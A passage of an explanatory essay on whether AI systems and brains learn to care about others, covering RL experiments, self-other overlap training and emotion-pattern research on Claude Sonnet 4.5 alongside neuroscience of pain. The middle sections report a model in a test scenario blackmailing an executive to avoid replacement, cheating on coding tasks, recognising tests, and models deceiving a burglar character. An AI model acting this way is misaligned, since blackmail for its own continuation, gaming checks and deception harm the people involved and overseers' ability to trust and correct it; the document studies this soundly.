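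In the last task, both agents move around an open field, and an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until the other one feeds it. Accidents also occasionally strand an agent. Yoshida and Man trained a single network on the experience of both agents, so it learned from being stranded as well as from seeing a stranded partner. The network still didn't learn to help without coupling.

These results are good evidence that an agent can know about another's need, and even use self-knowledge to detect it, without caring about it. They are weaker evidence against Millidge's mechanism, which requires the two agents' states to have similar codes. Here the partner's energy always reached the possessor's network as a separate input. In the simple value model, this is like giving the possessor's hunger the code (1, 0) and the partner's hunger the code (0, 1). These codes don't overlap, so no value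 spreads, even before any correction. A fairer test would feed both agents' energy through the same input and use a tag to mark whose it is.

### Systems with concern built in

Other experiments are sometimes mistaken for evidence of spontaneous spillover because they use an agent's own values to judge another's situation. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built a learner that follows the golden rule. Its first network is an ordinary value function. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary scene in which the learner and the other agent have swapped places, and the same network estimates how good it would be to be there. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns a weighted average:

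$$\beta \times \text{value in its own place} + (1-\beta) \times \text{value in the other's place}$$

Bussmann and colleagues call β "selfishness". The learner is an ordinary one at β = 1 and considers only the other agent at β = 0.

The experiment used a robot and a cat that wanders at random. When the two collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns a point for every step it keeps working, and a run lasts up to 500 steps. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also took longer to learn to survive, because getting rid of the cat removes the only threat to the robot.

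In a second task, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less to its collector than the one before. They split the batteries most equally when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot got fewer than the human.

The experiment shows that an agent's own value function can serve as a rough guide to another's welfare. But Bussmann and colleagues wrote the code that swaps the two agents even when the robot can't see the cat, and they chose β. They call this machinery ad hoc and hope later systems will learn it.

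Only the result for the fully selfish robot bears on spontaneous spillover. That robot could see the cat and learned to avoid being hit, yet it harmed the cat most often. This doesn't rule out spillover, because harming the cat made the robot safer, and a robot with a little concern for the cat might have done the same.

Bussmann and colleagues also recognise that some values transfer better than others. Falling from a height is bad for almost any agent with a body, but people can disagree about which foods are disgusting. They suggest a more cautious version that counts only negative rewards, so that the robot avoids doing things to others that would lower its own reward if done to it.

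In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, designers also set the amount of concern, as a number λ. Mahault Albarracin and colleagues tested their agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Agents that learned to predict their partners but had λ = 0 never cooperated with each other. With the same machinery and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

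The experiment is also useful for judging how sensitive a test of concern can be. If a player expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$, its best choice for the current round is to cooperate only when

$$\lambda > \frac{1+p}{5}$$

The threshold is 0.2 against a partner who is sure to defect and 0.4 against one who is sure to cooperate. An agent with λ = 0.1 would have weak concern for its partner but still usually defect. The game also couldn't distinguish spite from selfishness, because two purely spiteful agents both defected in 100% of rounds and two purely selfish ones both defected in 99.9%.

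An agent may also cooperate because it expects repayment. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose concern for its partner was fixed at λ = 0.3 with a partner that copied the agent's previous move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it planned one step ahead and 95% of the time when it planned two steps ahead, because it could then see that the partner would cooperate in return. A test for spillover therefore has to rule out repayment as the reason for cooperation.

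### Where a language model could keep value

Such a test is harder to design for a language model, because it isn't obvious what has value for the model. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, accurately predicting a character's funeral reduces error just as well as accurately predicting a wedding, so the model gets no values of its own that could spread to the characters.

A language model acting as an assistant may draw its apparent likes and dislikes from what it has learned about people. Reinforcement learning could add some value of the model's own, because situations such as failing a test or running out of time would come to predict a low reward. Some training methods use a separate value network to estimate the reward, but the finished assistant doesn't run it.

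Sofroniew and colleagues found evidence that many of Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences come from pretraining. They gave the model the same choices between activities before and after it was trained as an assistant. Its preferences were very similar, except that the preference for harmful tasks was weaker after the training. This fits the idea that value in language models travels from other people to the self.

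The patterns also responded to the assistant's own situation. In one coding session, when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, the pattern for "desperate" strengthened and the pattern for "happy" weakened. A shrinking token budget could therefore be a good way to test for spillover. Researchers could penalise a model for running out of tokens, then see whether it spares another agent's budget when it gains nothing by doing so.

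### One set of emotions for every character

Such a test would depend on whether a model represents the emotions of the role it plays in the same way as other people's emotions. To find out, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and gave each speaker a random emotion. They measured the patterns in Claude corresponding to each speaker's emotion, both while that speaker was talking and while the other one was.

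The pattern for the assistant's fear when the assistant is speaking is very similar to the pattern for the user's fear when the user is speaking. But the pattern for the current speaker's fear is nearly at right angles to the pattern for the other speaker's fear. The researchers found the same division when they replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model seems to have one set of emotion patterns for whoever is speaking and another for whoever isn't, and neither set is specific to the assistant.

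This evidence for empathy by default is mixed. When the model reads a frightened user's message, it uses the same pattern it would use for its own character's fear, so value attached to that pattern could apply to both. But when the model is choosing its reply, the user is the other speaker, and the pattern for the user's fear is nearly at right angles to the pattern for the assistant's. In the simple value model, almost no value would spread between them. The value model doesn't match the measurement exactly, because Sofroniew and colleagues compared only the part of the activity that distinguishes one emotion from another. Value could still spread through whatever else the two situations have in common.

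The researchers also found no pattern that tracks the assistant's mood throughout a conversation. The patterns they did find reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. A probe trained to detect emotions that a character feels but doesn't express did well on dialogues similar to its training data, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. The model may look up a character's earlier emotions when they become relevant instead of maintaining a mood. In that case, the assistant may have no lasting emotional state from which value could spread.

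The model's replies don't simply copy the user's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts that called for a reply in a different tone from the user's message. The emotions active at the end of the message were almost uncorrelated with those active just before the reply. The "loving" pattern rose in every case, including for a user who called the previous answer useless. In the Tylenol example, the user reports feeling great, so the rising fear pattern reflects the danger to the user rather than the user's feelings.

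This looks more like concern than emotional contagion, but the model may have learned it from considerate writers or from its training as a helpful assistant.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found that models from several families also represent people's emotions in specific regions. They studied how models infer emotions from text, which doesn't show whether the models use the same regions for their own role.

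### What steering the emotions did

Sofroniew and colleagues also strengthened and weakened emotion patterns, a method called steering, to see how the assistant's behaviour would change. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system that a company is about to replace. Alex learns from company emails that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Each change in the table is 5% of the typical size of the model's activity.

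| Change | Runs in which Alex blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

The same patterns affected cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" pattern strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly boosted. Sometimes the model's written reasoning gave no sign of desperation.

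In a related version of the blackmail scenario, the researchers tracked the "desperate" pattern as the model read the emails. It rose sharply at Kyle's message begging someone who knew about the affair to keep it private, and it was high again when Alex decided to threaten him. The model therefore used the same representation for Kyle's desperation and for Alex's. This didn't protect Kyle, and when the researchers strengthened the pattern, Alex became more likely to exploit him.

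Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects didn't depend only on whether an emotion was positive or negative. Strongly amplifying "angry" made Alex expose the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Amplifying "loving" didn't reliably serve the other person's interests. One user was frightened because they believed their paintings predicted disasters. The model normally suggested other explanations and ways to test the belief, but with "loving" amplified, it told the user not to fear their gift.

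These experiments show that emotion patterns influence what the assistant does, but they don't show that another person's suffering has negative value for it. The behavioural tests used patterns derived from stories, and these patterns mostly resemble those for the current speaker. A test of spillover would strengthen the patterns for the *other* speaker's distress and measure whether the assistant became less willing to cause such distress.

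Researchers also disagree about what the patterns represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they may represent the kind of situation the model detects, which correlates with emotion because people describe situations in emotional language. The "desperate" pattern might then mean roughly that somebody has little time and few options, which is true of both Kyle and Alex and would explain why the pattern responds to both. Strengthening it would change how the model represents its own situation, and the model would then do what characters in that situation tend to do.

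### Training a model to treat others like itself

Instead of looking for shared representations, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create them. Their method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. One prompt tells the model that it has the goal of stealing an item and asks which room it would suggest to itself. The other gives the goal to a burglar called Bob and asks which room the model would suggest to him. The researchers ran the model on both, recorded the output of one attention layer, and trained the model to reduce the average squared difference:

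$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a^{\text{self}}_i - a^{\text{other}}_i\right)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $n$ is the number of units. The loss has no term for honesty and doesn't reward any particular answer.

Carauleanu and colleagues then tested the models on a longer scenario. In the scenario, the model is in a house with Bob, and only the model knows which room contains an expensive object and which contains a cheap one. Both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. An answer counted as deceptive if it sent Bob to the cheap object. The team trained each model five times with different random seeds and tested every version on 250 examples.

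| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

An earlier workshop version of the paper tested only Mistral and reported a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. All three models are far weaker than current ones.

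The effect carried over to some new situations. In a competitive treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time. The training did little harm to general ability. On a standard conversation test scored out of 10, Mistral's score hardly changed and the larger models lost about 0.4 points. The models could also still distinguish themselves from Bob. When he had seen an object somewhere other than its current location, Mistral and Gemma always reported correctly where he thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

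Critics object that we usually want an AI system to treat other people's wishes differently from its own. If somebody wants a coffee, the system should bring them one, not get one for itself. In the burglar scenarios, Bob always wants the same object as the model, so the room the model would choose for itself is also the honest answer. If Bob wanted the cheap object instead, a model that treated him exactly like itself would send him to the expensive one, which would be neither honest nor helpful. Testing that case would show whether the models had learned to be honest with Bob or only to name the room they would choose for themselves.

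Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that many tasks depend on telling self and other apart. They used narrow prompts and directly changed the activity of only one layer. For larger experiments, they propose adding a term to the loss to preserve the model's abilities.

Another objection is that a capable system would distinguish itself from the person it is talking to, and could undo the training once it was able to choose its own goals. This objection applies to other ways of training good behaviour too. Supporters reply that the method has an advantage over most of them because it acts on the model's internal activity. A deceptive model can learn to give answers its trainers approve of, but an internal similarity may be harder to fake.

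The paper also includes a reinforcement-learning experiment, which shows that overlap may have little to do with empathy. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows the blue one. Carauleanu and colleagues rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the fake landmark, where it gets trapped. They then continued training with the same reward but added a loss term to increase overlap. Afterwards, the blue agent behaved much like one that had never been rewarded for deception.

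In this experiment, however, the "self" activity is the blue agent's activity when the red agent is out of view, and the "other" activity is its response to the same scene with the red agent added. Making the two more alike trains the blue agent to react less to the red one. An agent that ignores its follower can neither trap nor help it. This also explains why overlap distinguished the original deceptive agents from honest ones with 94–100% accuracy. The honest agents had no use for the red agent's position, so their activity hardly needed to depend on it.

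Fine-tuning for overlap therefore shows that making a system's responses to self and other more similar can change its behavior. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce that much similarity, or that value would come with it. The language models before fine-tuning are better evidence about the overlap that ordinary training produces. They misled Bob in 74–100% of cases, despite whatever overlap they had already developed. But the prompt had told them to want the object for themselves, so they may just have been playing a role.

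The results for Gemma also make it hard to say which kind of overlap matters. Its deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the average overlap in its feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, didn't change. Carauleanu and colleagues found an increase only when they measured overlap in the attention layers, the type they trained directly.

It is also unclear whether trained overlap would last. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the blue agent still had a reward for deception, but the overlap loss was active throughout, so it could restore any overlap that learning from the reward removed. To test whether the overlap survives without the loss, researchers would have to turn it off and let the agent keep learning from the reward.

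## What brains show about shared states and their value

No experiment has yet shown an artificial system learning to value another's condition through ordinary training alone, so the best evidence that this can happen comes from animals, especially people. Brains learn from reward, and most people dislike seeing others suffer. Millidge explains this dislike as value that has spread from one's own states to similar states in others. If he is right, a person's brain should use some of the same machinery to represent their own pain and other people's, and that shared machinery should represent the pain as bad in both cases.

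### Felt pain and observed pain

In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Singer and colleagues scanned the brains of volunteers who either received a painful stimulus or saw a signal that a loved one in the same room was receiving one. Two regions, the anterior insula and the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, became active in both cases, and more so in people with higher empathy scores. Regions that process bodily sensation responded only to the volunteers' own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of someone else's pain but not the sensation.

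This would be close to what empathy by default needs, because the shared part would be the evaluative part. But the insula and cingulate respond to many things besides pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of over 3,500 imaging studies in which these regions were among the most frequently active across all kinds of tasks. Both kinds of pain may activate them just by attracting attention.

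Krishnan and colleagues therefore looked for finer patterns. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Their 28 participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on a forearm or foot. In another session, they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined that the injuries were their own. They rated the intensity of the pain after every trial.

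Earlier research had identified a pattern of brain activity that tracks a person's own pain. Krishnan and colleagues trained a program to find a second pattern that tracks the intensity of observed pain. They then tested how often each pattern could be used to distinguish high pain from low, where guessing would be right half the time.

| | Own pain | Observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for own pain | 100% | 32% |
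| Pattern for observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither pattern did significantly better or worse than chance on the other kind of pain. The pattern for observed pain relied mostly on regions people use to think about others' thoughts. Even within the parts of the insula and cingulate that were active in both sessions, the two patterns were negatively correlated.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of sharing, in which seeing an injury produces a weaker copy of the pain. It is weaker evidence that feeling pain and seeing someone else's injury share nothing in the brain. The patterns track how intense pain is, so they could leave out anything that is the same for every painful event. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method isn't the most sensitive way to find shared representations.

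The separation is less clean in other data. *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2024) applied the patterns to data from 175 people in three groups, who had looked at painful and harmless pictures. In two of the groups, the pattern for own pain responded more to the painful pictures. The effect was clearest in people who say they feel pain themselves when they see someone get hurt. The study also tested two versions of the pattern for observed pain, made by different teams. The two versions differed in how well they recognised observed pain, and neither identified the people who say they feel others' pain.

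Up to a quarter of people report feeling others' pain in this way. In *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025), the same researchers gave participants electric shocks and led them to believe that the experimenter was getting shocks too. They then trained a program to tell from brain activity whose shock it was. The program was less accurate for people who feel others' pain, which is roughly what we would expect from a weaker agent tag, at least in the regions that respond to pain. In the simple value model, a weaker tag lets more value spread and makes it last longer.

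Similar brain activity doesn't guarantee concern, though. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses*, a study of 54 people, found similar patterns in the insula and cingulate for felt and observed pain. Lonelier participants felt less empathic even though their neural responses were intact.

### Recording and silencing neurons in rats

Each point in an fMRI image combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, so two separate groups of neurons can look like one. To avoid this, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, used electrodes to record from individual neurons. They recorded while a rat watched another rat get foot shocks, while it felt painful heat from a laser, and while it heard a tone it had learned to fear.

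Of the 59 neurons that responded to the other rat's shocks, 28 also responded to the rat's own pain. About three would do so by chance. Only 3 of the 28 also responded to the tone, so most weren't reacting to alarming events in general.

Carrillo and colleagues then trained a program to read the strength of the other rat's shocks from 69 neurons. Without further training, it could also estimate the strength of the laser, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual strengths. A program trained on the laser couldn't read the other rat's shocks, because it relied on the neurons with the clearest signals of the rat's own pain, and those neurons carried no information about the other rat. So the rats used some neurons for both their own pain and another rat's, and other neurons only for their own.

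In a separate group of rats, six received a drug that temporarily silences the region and eight received salt water as controls. The drugged rats froze much less than the controls when another rat got shocks, but just as much at the tone. The region therefore contributes to the reaction to another's distress, but the drug silenced all the neurons there, so the experiment doesn't show that the shared ones were responsible.

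Freezing also protects the rat that freezes and doesn't help the rat being shocked. Carrillo and colleagues distinguish emotional contagion, in which an animal catches another's distress, from empathy, which also requires the animal to understand that the distress belongs to someone else.

Rats react strongly to another rat's shocks only if they have been shocked themselves. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a rat hears its own squeaks while it is in pain and learns to connect the two, so another rat's squeaks later activate the same neurons as its own pain. If so, the rat's reaction may be a forecast of danger to itself, like the kitchen robot's concern for a cook who might drop its tray. In that case, the value may not have spread through a shared concept of pain.

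The recordings also hint at the effect of repetition. Between the first five trials and the last five, the region's response to the other rat's shocks weakened, while its response to the observer's own pain didn't. Byrnes's argument predicts this difference, because the other rat's shocks never hurt the observer. But the response to the tone also weakened, even though the rats froze slightly more at it in later trials. A weaker response in this region therefore doesn't show that a rat has stopped caring about the signal.

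### How the frontal cortex separates people

Brains also have to keep track of what other people want. Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, had people choose for themselves or for a partner. Participants' brains modelled the partner's choices with the same computations as their own, but in a neighbouring region. When they chose for the partner, the two regions swapped roles. The division was therefore between the choice they were making and the one they were only modelling, rather than between self and other. Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion patterns have a similar division between the current speaker and the other speaker.

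In *Basis functions for complex social decisions in dorsomedial frontal cortex*, Wittmann, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the brain can also combine information about several people. They scanned 56 participants who saw performance scores for themselves, a partner and two opponents, in random order. The participants learned only afterwards which comparison to make: themselves against an opponent, their partner against an opponent, or one team against the other.

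A participant could answer by remembering four scores. But three differences are enough, because no question requires the total. Suppose the scores are 5, 3, 4 and 1, in the order they appear. Subtracting the last two from the first two gives

$$5 + 3 - 4 - 1 = 3$$

and subtracting the middle two from the outer two gives

$$5 - 3 - 4 + 1 = -1$$

The first difference compares the teams if the first two players are partners. Half the sum of the two differences is 1, which is the first player's lead over the third. Other combinations give the remaining comparisons.

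Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain between the two hemispheres, tracked these differences but not the total. One area also tracked the participant's own score and another tracked the partner's, so the brain used a compressed code alongside information labeled by person.

An online version with 795 people showed a drawback of the compression. Some participants had to compare teams as well as individuals, which makes the compressed code more useful. They were more accurate the first time they had to compare two individuals, but the scores of irrelevant players also influenced them more. For example, a partner's high score made them more confident in their own. Sharing did blur the line between people here, as Millidge would expect. But a similar blurring occurred when people compared counts of finger taps, so it doesn't depend on anything to do with empathy.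 The shared code is also a description of differences between players, not a model of the self that the brain extends to others.

An earlier experiment suggests that the brain actively limits confusion between self and other, partly through the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. In *Causal manipulation of self-other mergence in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex*, Wittmann, Trudel and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate their own and others' abilities in short games. Participants' own recent results influenced how good they thought the other players were. This influence grew in 28 people after the researchers used 40 seconds of magnetic stimulation to reduce activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. It didn't grow in another 28 people who received the stimulation at the top of the head.

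Another region, the right temporoparietal junction, may help with this. *Self-other control*, a review, describes experiments in which disrupting this region made people worse at stopping themselves from imitating others, and stimulating it made them better at taking another's perspective. If brains merge self and other by default, value could spread easily at first. But participants in Wittmann's games merged estimates of ability, and nobody measured whether they cared more about the other players.

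### Lowering the observer's own pain

One way to test whether a robot reuses its own decision process to predict the cook is to change that process and see whether its predictions change too. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, did something similar with people. They gave about half of 102 volunteers a placebo they believed was a strong painkiller. All 102 volunteers then received electric shocks and watched another person apparently receive them.

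The placebo group rated their own pain lower than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations. They also rated the other person's pain lower, by 0.52, and found it less unpleasant to watch, by 0.44. Activity in the insula and cingulate was lower for both their own pain and the other person's. The researchers had told participants that the treatment wouldn't change the other person's pain.

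Placebo painkillers work partly through the brain's own opioids. In a second experiment, all 50 participants received the placebo treatment, and half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Those who took naltrexone gave higher ratings for their own pain, the other person's pain and the unpleasantness of watching, so the placebo's effects on all three had apparently disappeared.

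These results are the best evidence for Millidge's view in this literature. They suggest that people judge someone else's pain partly with whatever determines how bad their own pain is at that moment, and that the unpleasantness changes along with the judgement. Another possible explanation is that people who feel only mild shocks conclude that the machine gives mild shocks, even if they know they have taken a painkiller, and so expect the other person to suffer less without using their own pain system. The treatment might also have made unpleasant things in general less upsetting.

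Later results are mixed. In *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, a placebo reduced people's own pain and the unpleasantness they felt when watching someone else's, but not how much pain they thought the other person felt. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) found no reduction specific to bodily sensation when people looked at lifelike pictures of pain.

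In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove the influence of people's beliefs about painkillers. They gave 35 people naltrexone and a placebo in separate sessions, and described both as aids for brain scanning. They predicted that blocking opioids would worsen both first-hand and empathic pain. Instead, people on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found another person's shocks less unpleasant to watch. Naltrexone didn't significantly change their ratings of the other person's pain or how long they could keep a hand in cold water.

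Felt pain and the unpleasantness of watching someone else in pain again moved in the same direction, which supports a link between them. But the researchers had predicted the opposite direction from their account of opioids, so the mechanism is uncertain. Braunstein and colleagues add that no independent group has yet replicated their laboratory's placebo studies.

### People who have never felt pain

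If people care about others' pain because the value they place on their own has spread to it, people who have never felt pain should care little about it. Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested this with patients born insensitive to pain. The patients rated painful situations described in words much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries that didn't show how the injured person reacted, they rated the pain lower on average and had weaker aversive reactions than other people.

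The patients' ratings of the verbal descriptions suggest that they knew which injuries hurt. Their weaker reactions to the videos are therefore some evidence that experiencing pain adds something to that knowledge. In other people, part of the aversion to seeing an injury may come from having felt pain themselves.

But a normal history of pain isn't necessary for empathy. Danziger and colleagues found that the patients' judgements of pain depended strongly on their emotional empathy, and didn't find this relationship in other people. In a later imaging study, summarised by the British Psychological Society, patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in regions that people use to take another's perspective. They may have worked out what the injured person felt and cared about it. Spillover could still explain some of that concern, because the patients have presumably known fear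 and grief, and a face in pain resembles a face in other kinds of distress.

### Learning to value someone's happiness

Another person's feelings can also gain value by predicting something good for the observer. Yi Zhang, Leor Hackel and their colleagues tested this in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Participants watched a cartoon character have good and bad experiences, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, they gained or lost money. The character's happiness predicted a gain for some participants and a loss for others.

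The participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes. According to Wachtel's university article about the research, *How the Brain Learns to Care*, this continued even after the rewards stopped. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and sometimes lost points by choosing one the character would like. Those who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

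So the value outlasted the reward and affected choices that required giving something up. This is consistent with Byrnes's view, which expects learned value to fade only as people discover that the reward no longer comes. At the kitchen robot's learning rate, 59% of a value would remain after five unrewarded experiences. A stricter study would show participants many more happy scenes without reward and test them again weeks later.

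This learning also differs from spillover. Participants came to value the character's happiness because it predicted money, not because it resembled their own, and the researchers could make it predict a loss instead. Wachtel reports that the researchers think this could help explain why empathy often grows in families, classrooms and teams, where one person's success tends to benefit everyone. Empathy may be harder to develop in competition. An AI system that works with people might learn to value their happiness in the same way, for as long as its rewards depended on it.

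### Pleasure at a rival's loss

Someone who enjoys watching a rival lose still understands that the loss is bad for the rival. If value simply spread from similar states, the rival's disappointment would feel at least slightly unpleasant to the observer. Either the observer's brain doesn't share the disappointment, or something else reverses its effect.

*Self-Other Mergence in the Frontal Cortex during Cooperation and Competition* (Wittmann, Kolling and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar reversal in how people judge ability. Participants rated their own ability higher when they worked with a strong performer and lower when they competed against one, so the same information about the other person had opposite effects depending on the relationship. These were judgements of ability, not feelings about winning or losing, but they show that a brain can use another person's state without copying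 whether that state is positive or negative.

Learning could produce the reversal without a special mechanism. A competitor's losses have often been one's own gains, so a value model would learn to predict good outcomes from them. Alternatively, the brain could have an innate rule for enemies, as Byrnes proposes. In either case, the value of another person's state depends on more than its resemblance to one's own.

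### What evolution may have added

An adult's reactions to other people reflect both learning and whatever evolution built in. *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex* mentions a proposal that emotional contagion began with parental behaviour. A parent that reacts to its young's distress will raise more of them, so selection would have favoured a reaction that doesn't fade. It would also have favoured directing concern towards relatives and allies, and suppressing it in a fight.

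Quite different defaults could therefore produce the same adult:

| What learning does by itself | What evolution adds | The adult |
|---|---|---|
| Value spreads and lasts | Suppression towards rivals | Cares about most people, but not rivals |
| Value spreads and then fades | A reward that restores it for friends and people in distress | The same |
| Value never spreads | A reward that creates concern from nothing | The same |

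An artificial system without the added mechanisms would care about nearly everyone in the first case, care briefly in the second, and never care in the third. Brain scans of adults can't distinguish these cases, because they show only the combined result. Even the placebo experiments, which come closest to showing shared value, don't show whether ordinary learning or an innate reward maintains it.

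Animals that live mostly alone could provide better evidence. Millidge expects some empathy in any mammal, but a solitary species would have been under less evolutionary pressure to care about anyone except its mates and young. If adults of such a species still disliked the distress of unfamiliar animals that had never affected them, even after seeing it many times, a special mechanism would be a less likely explanation.
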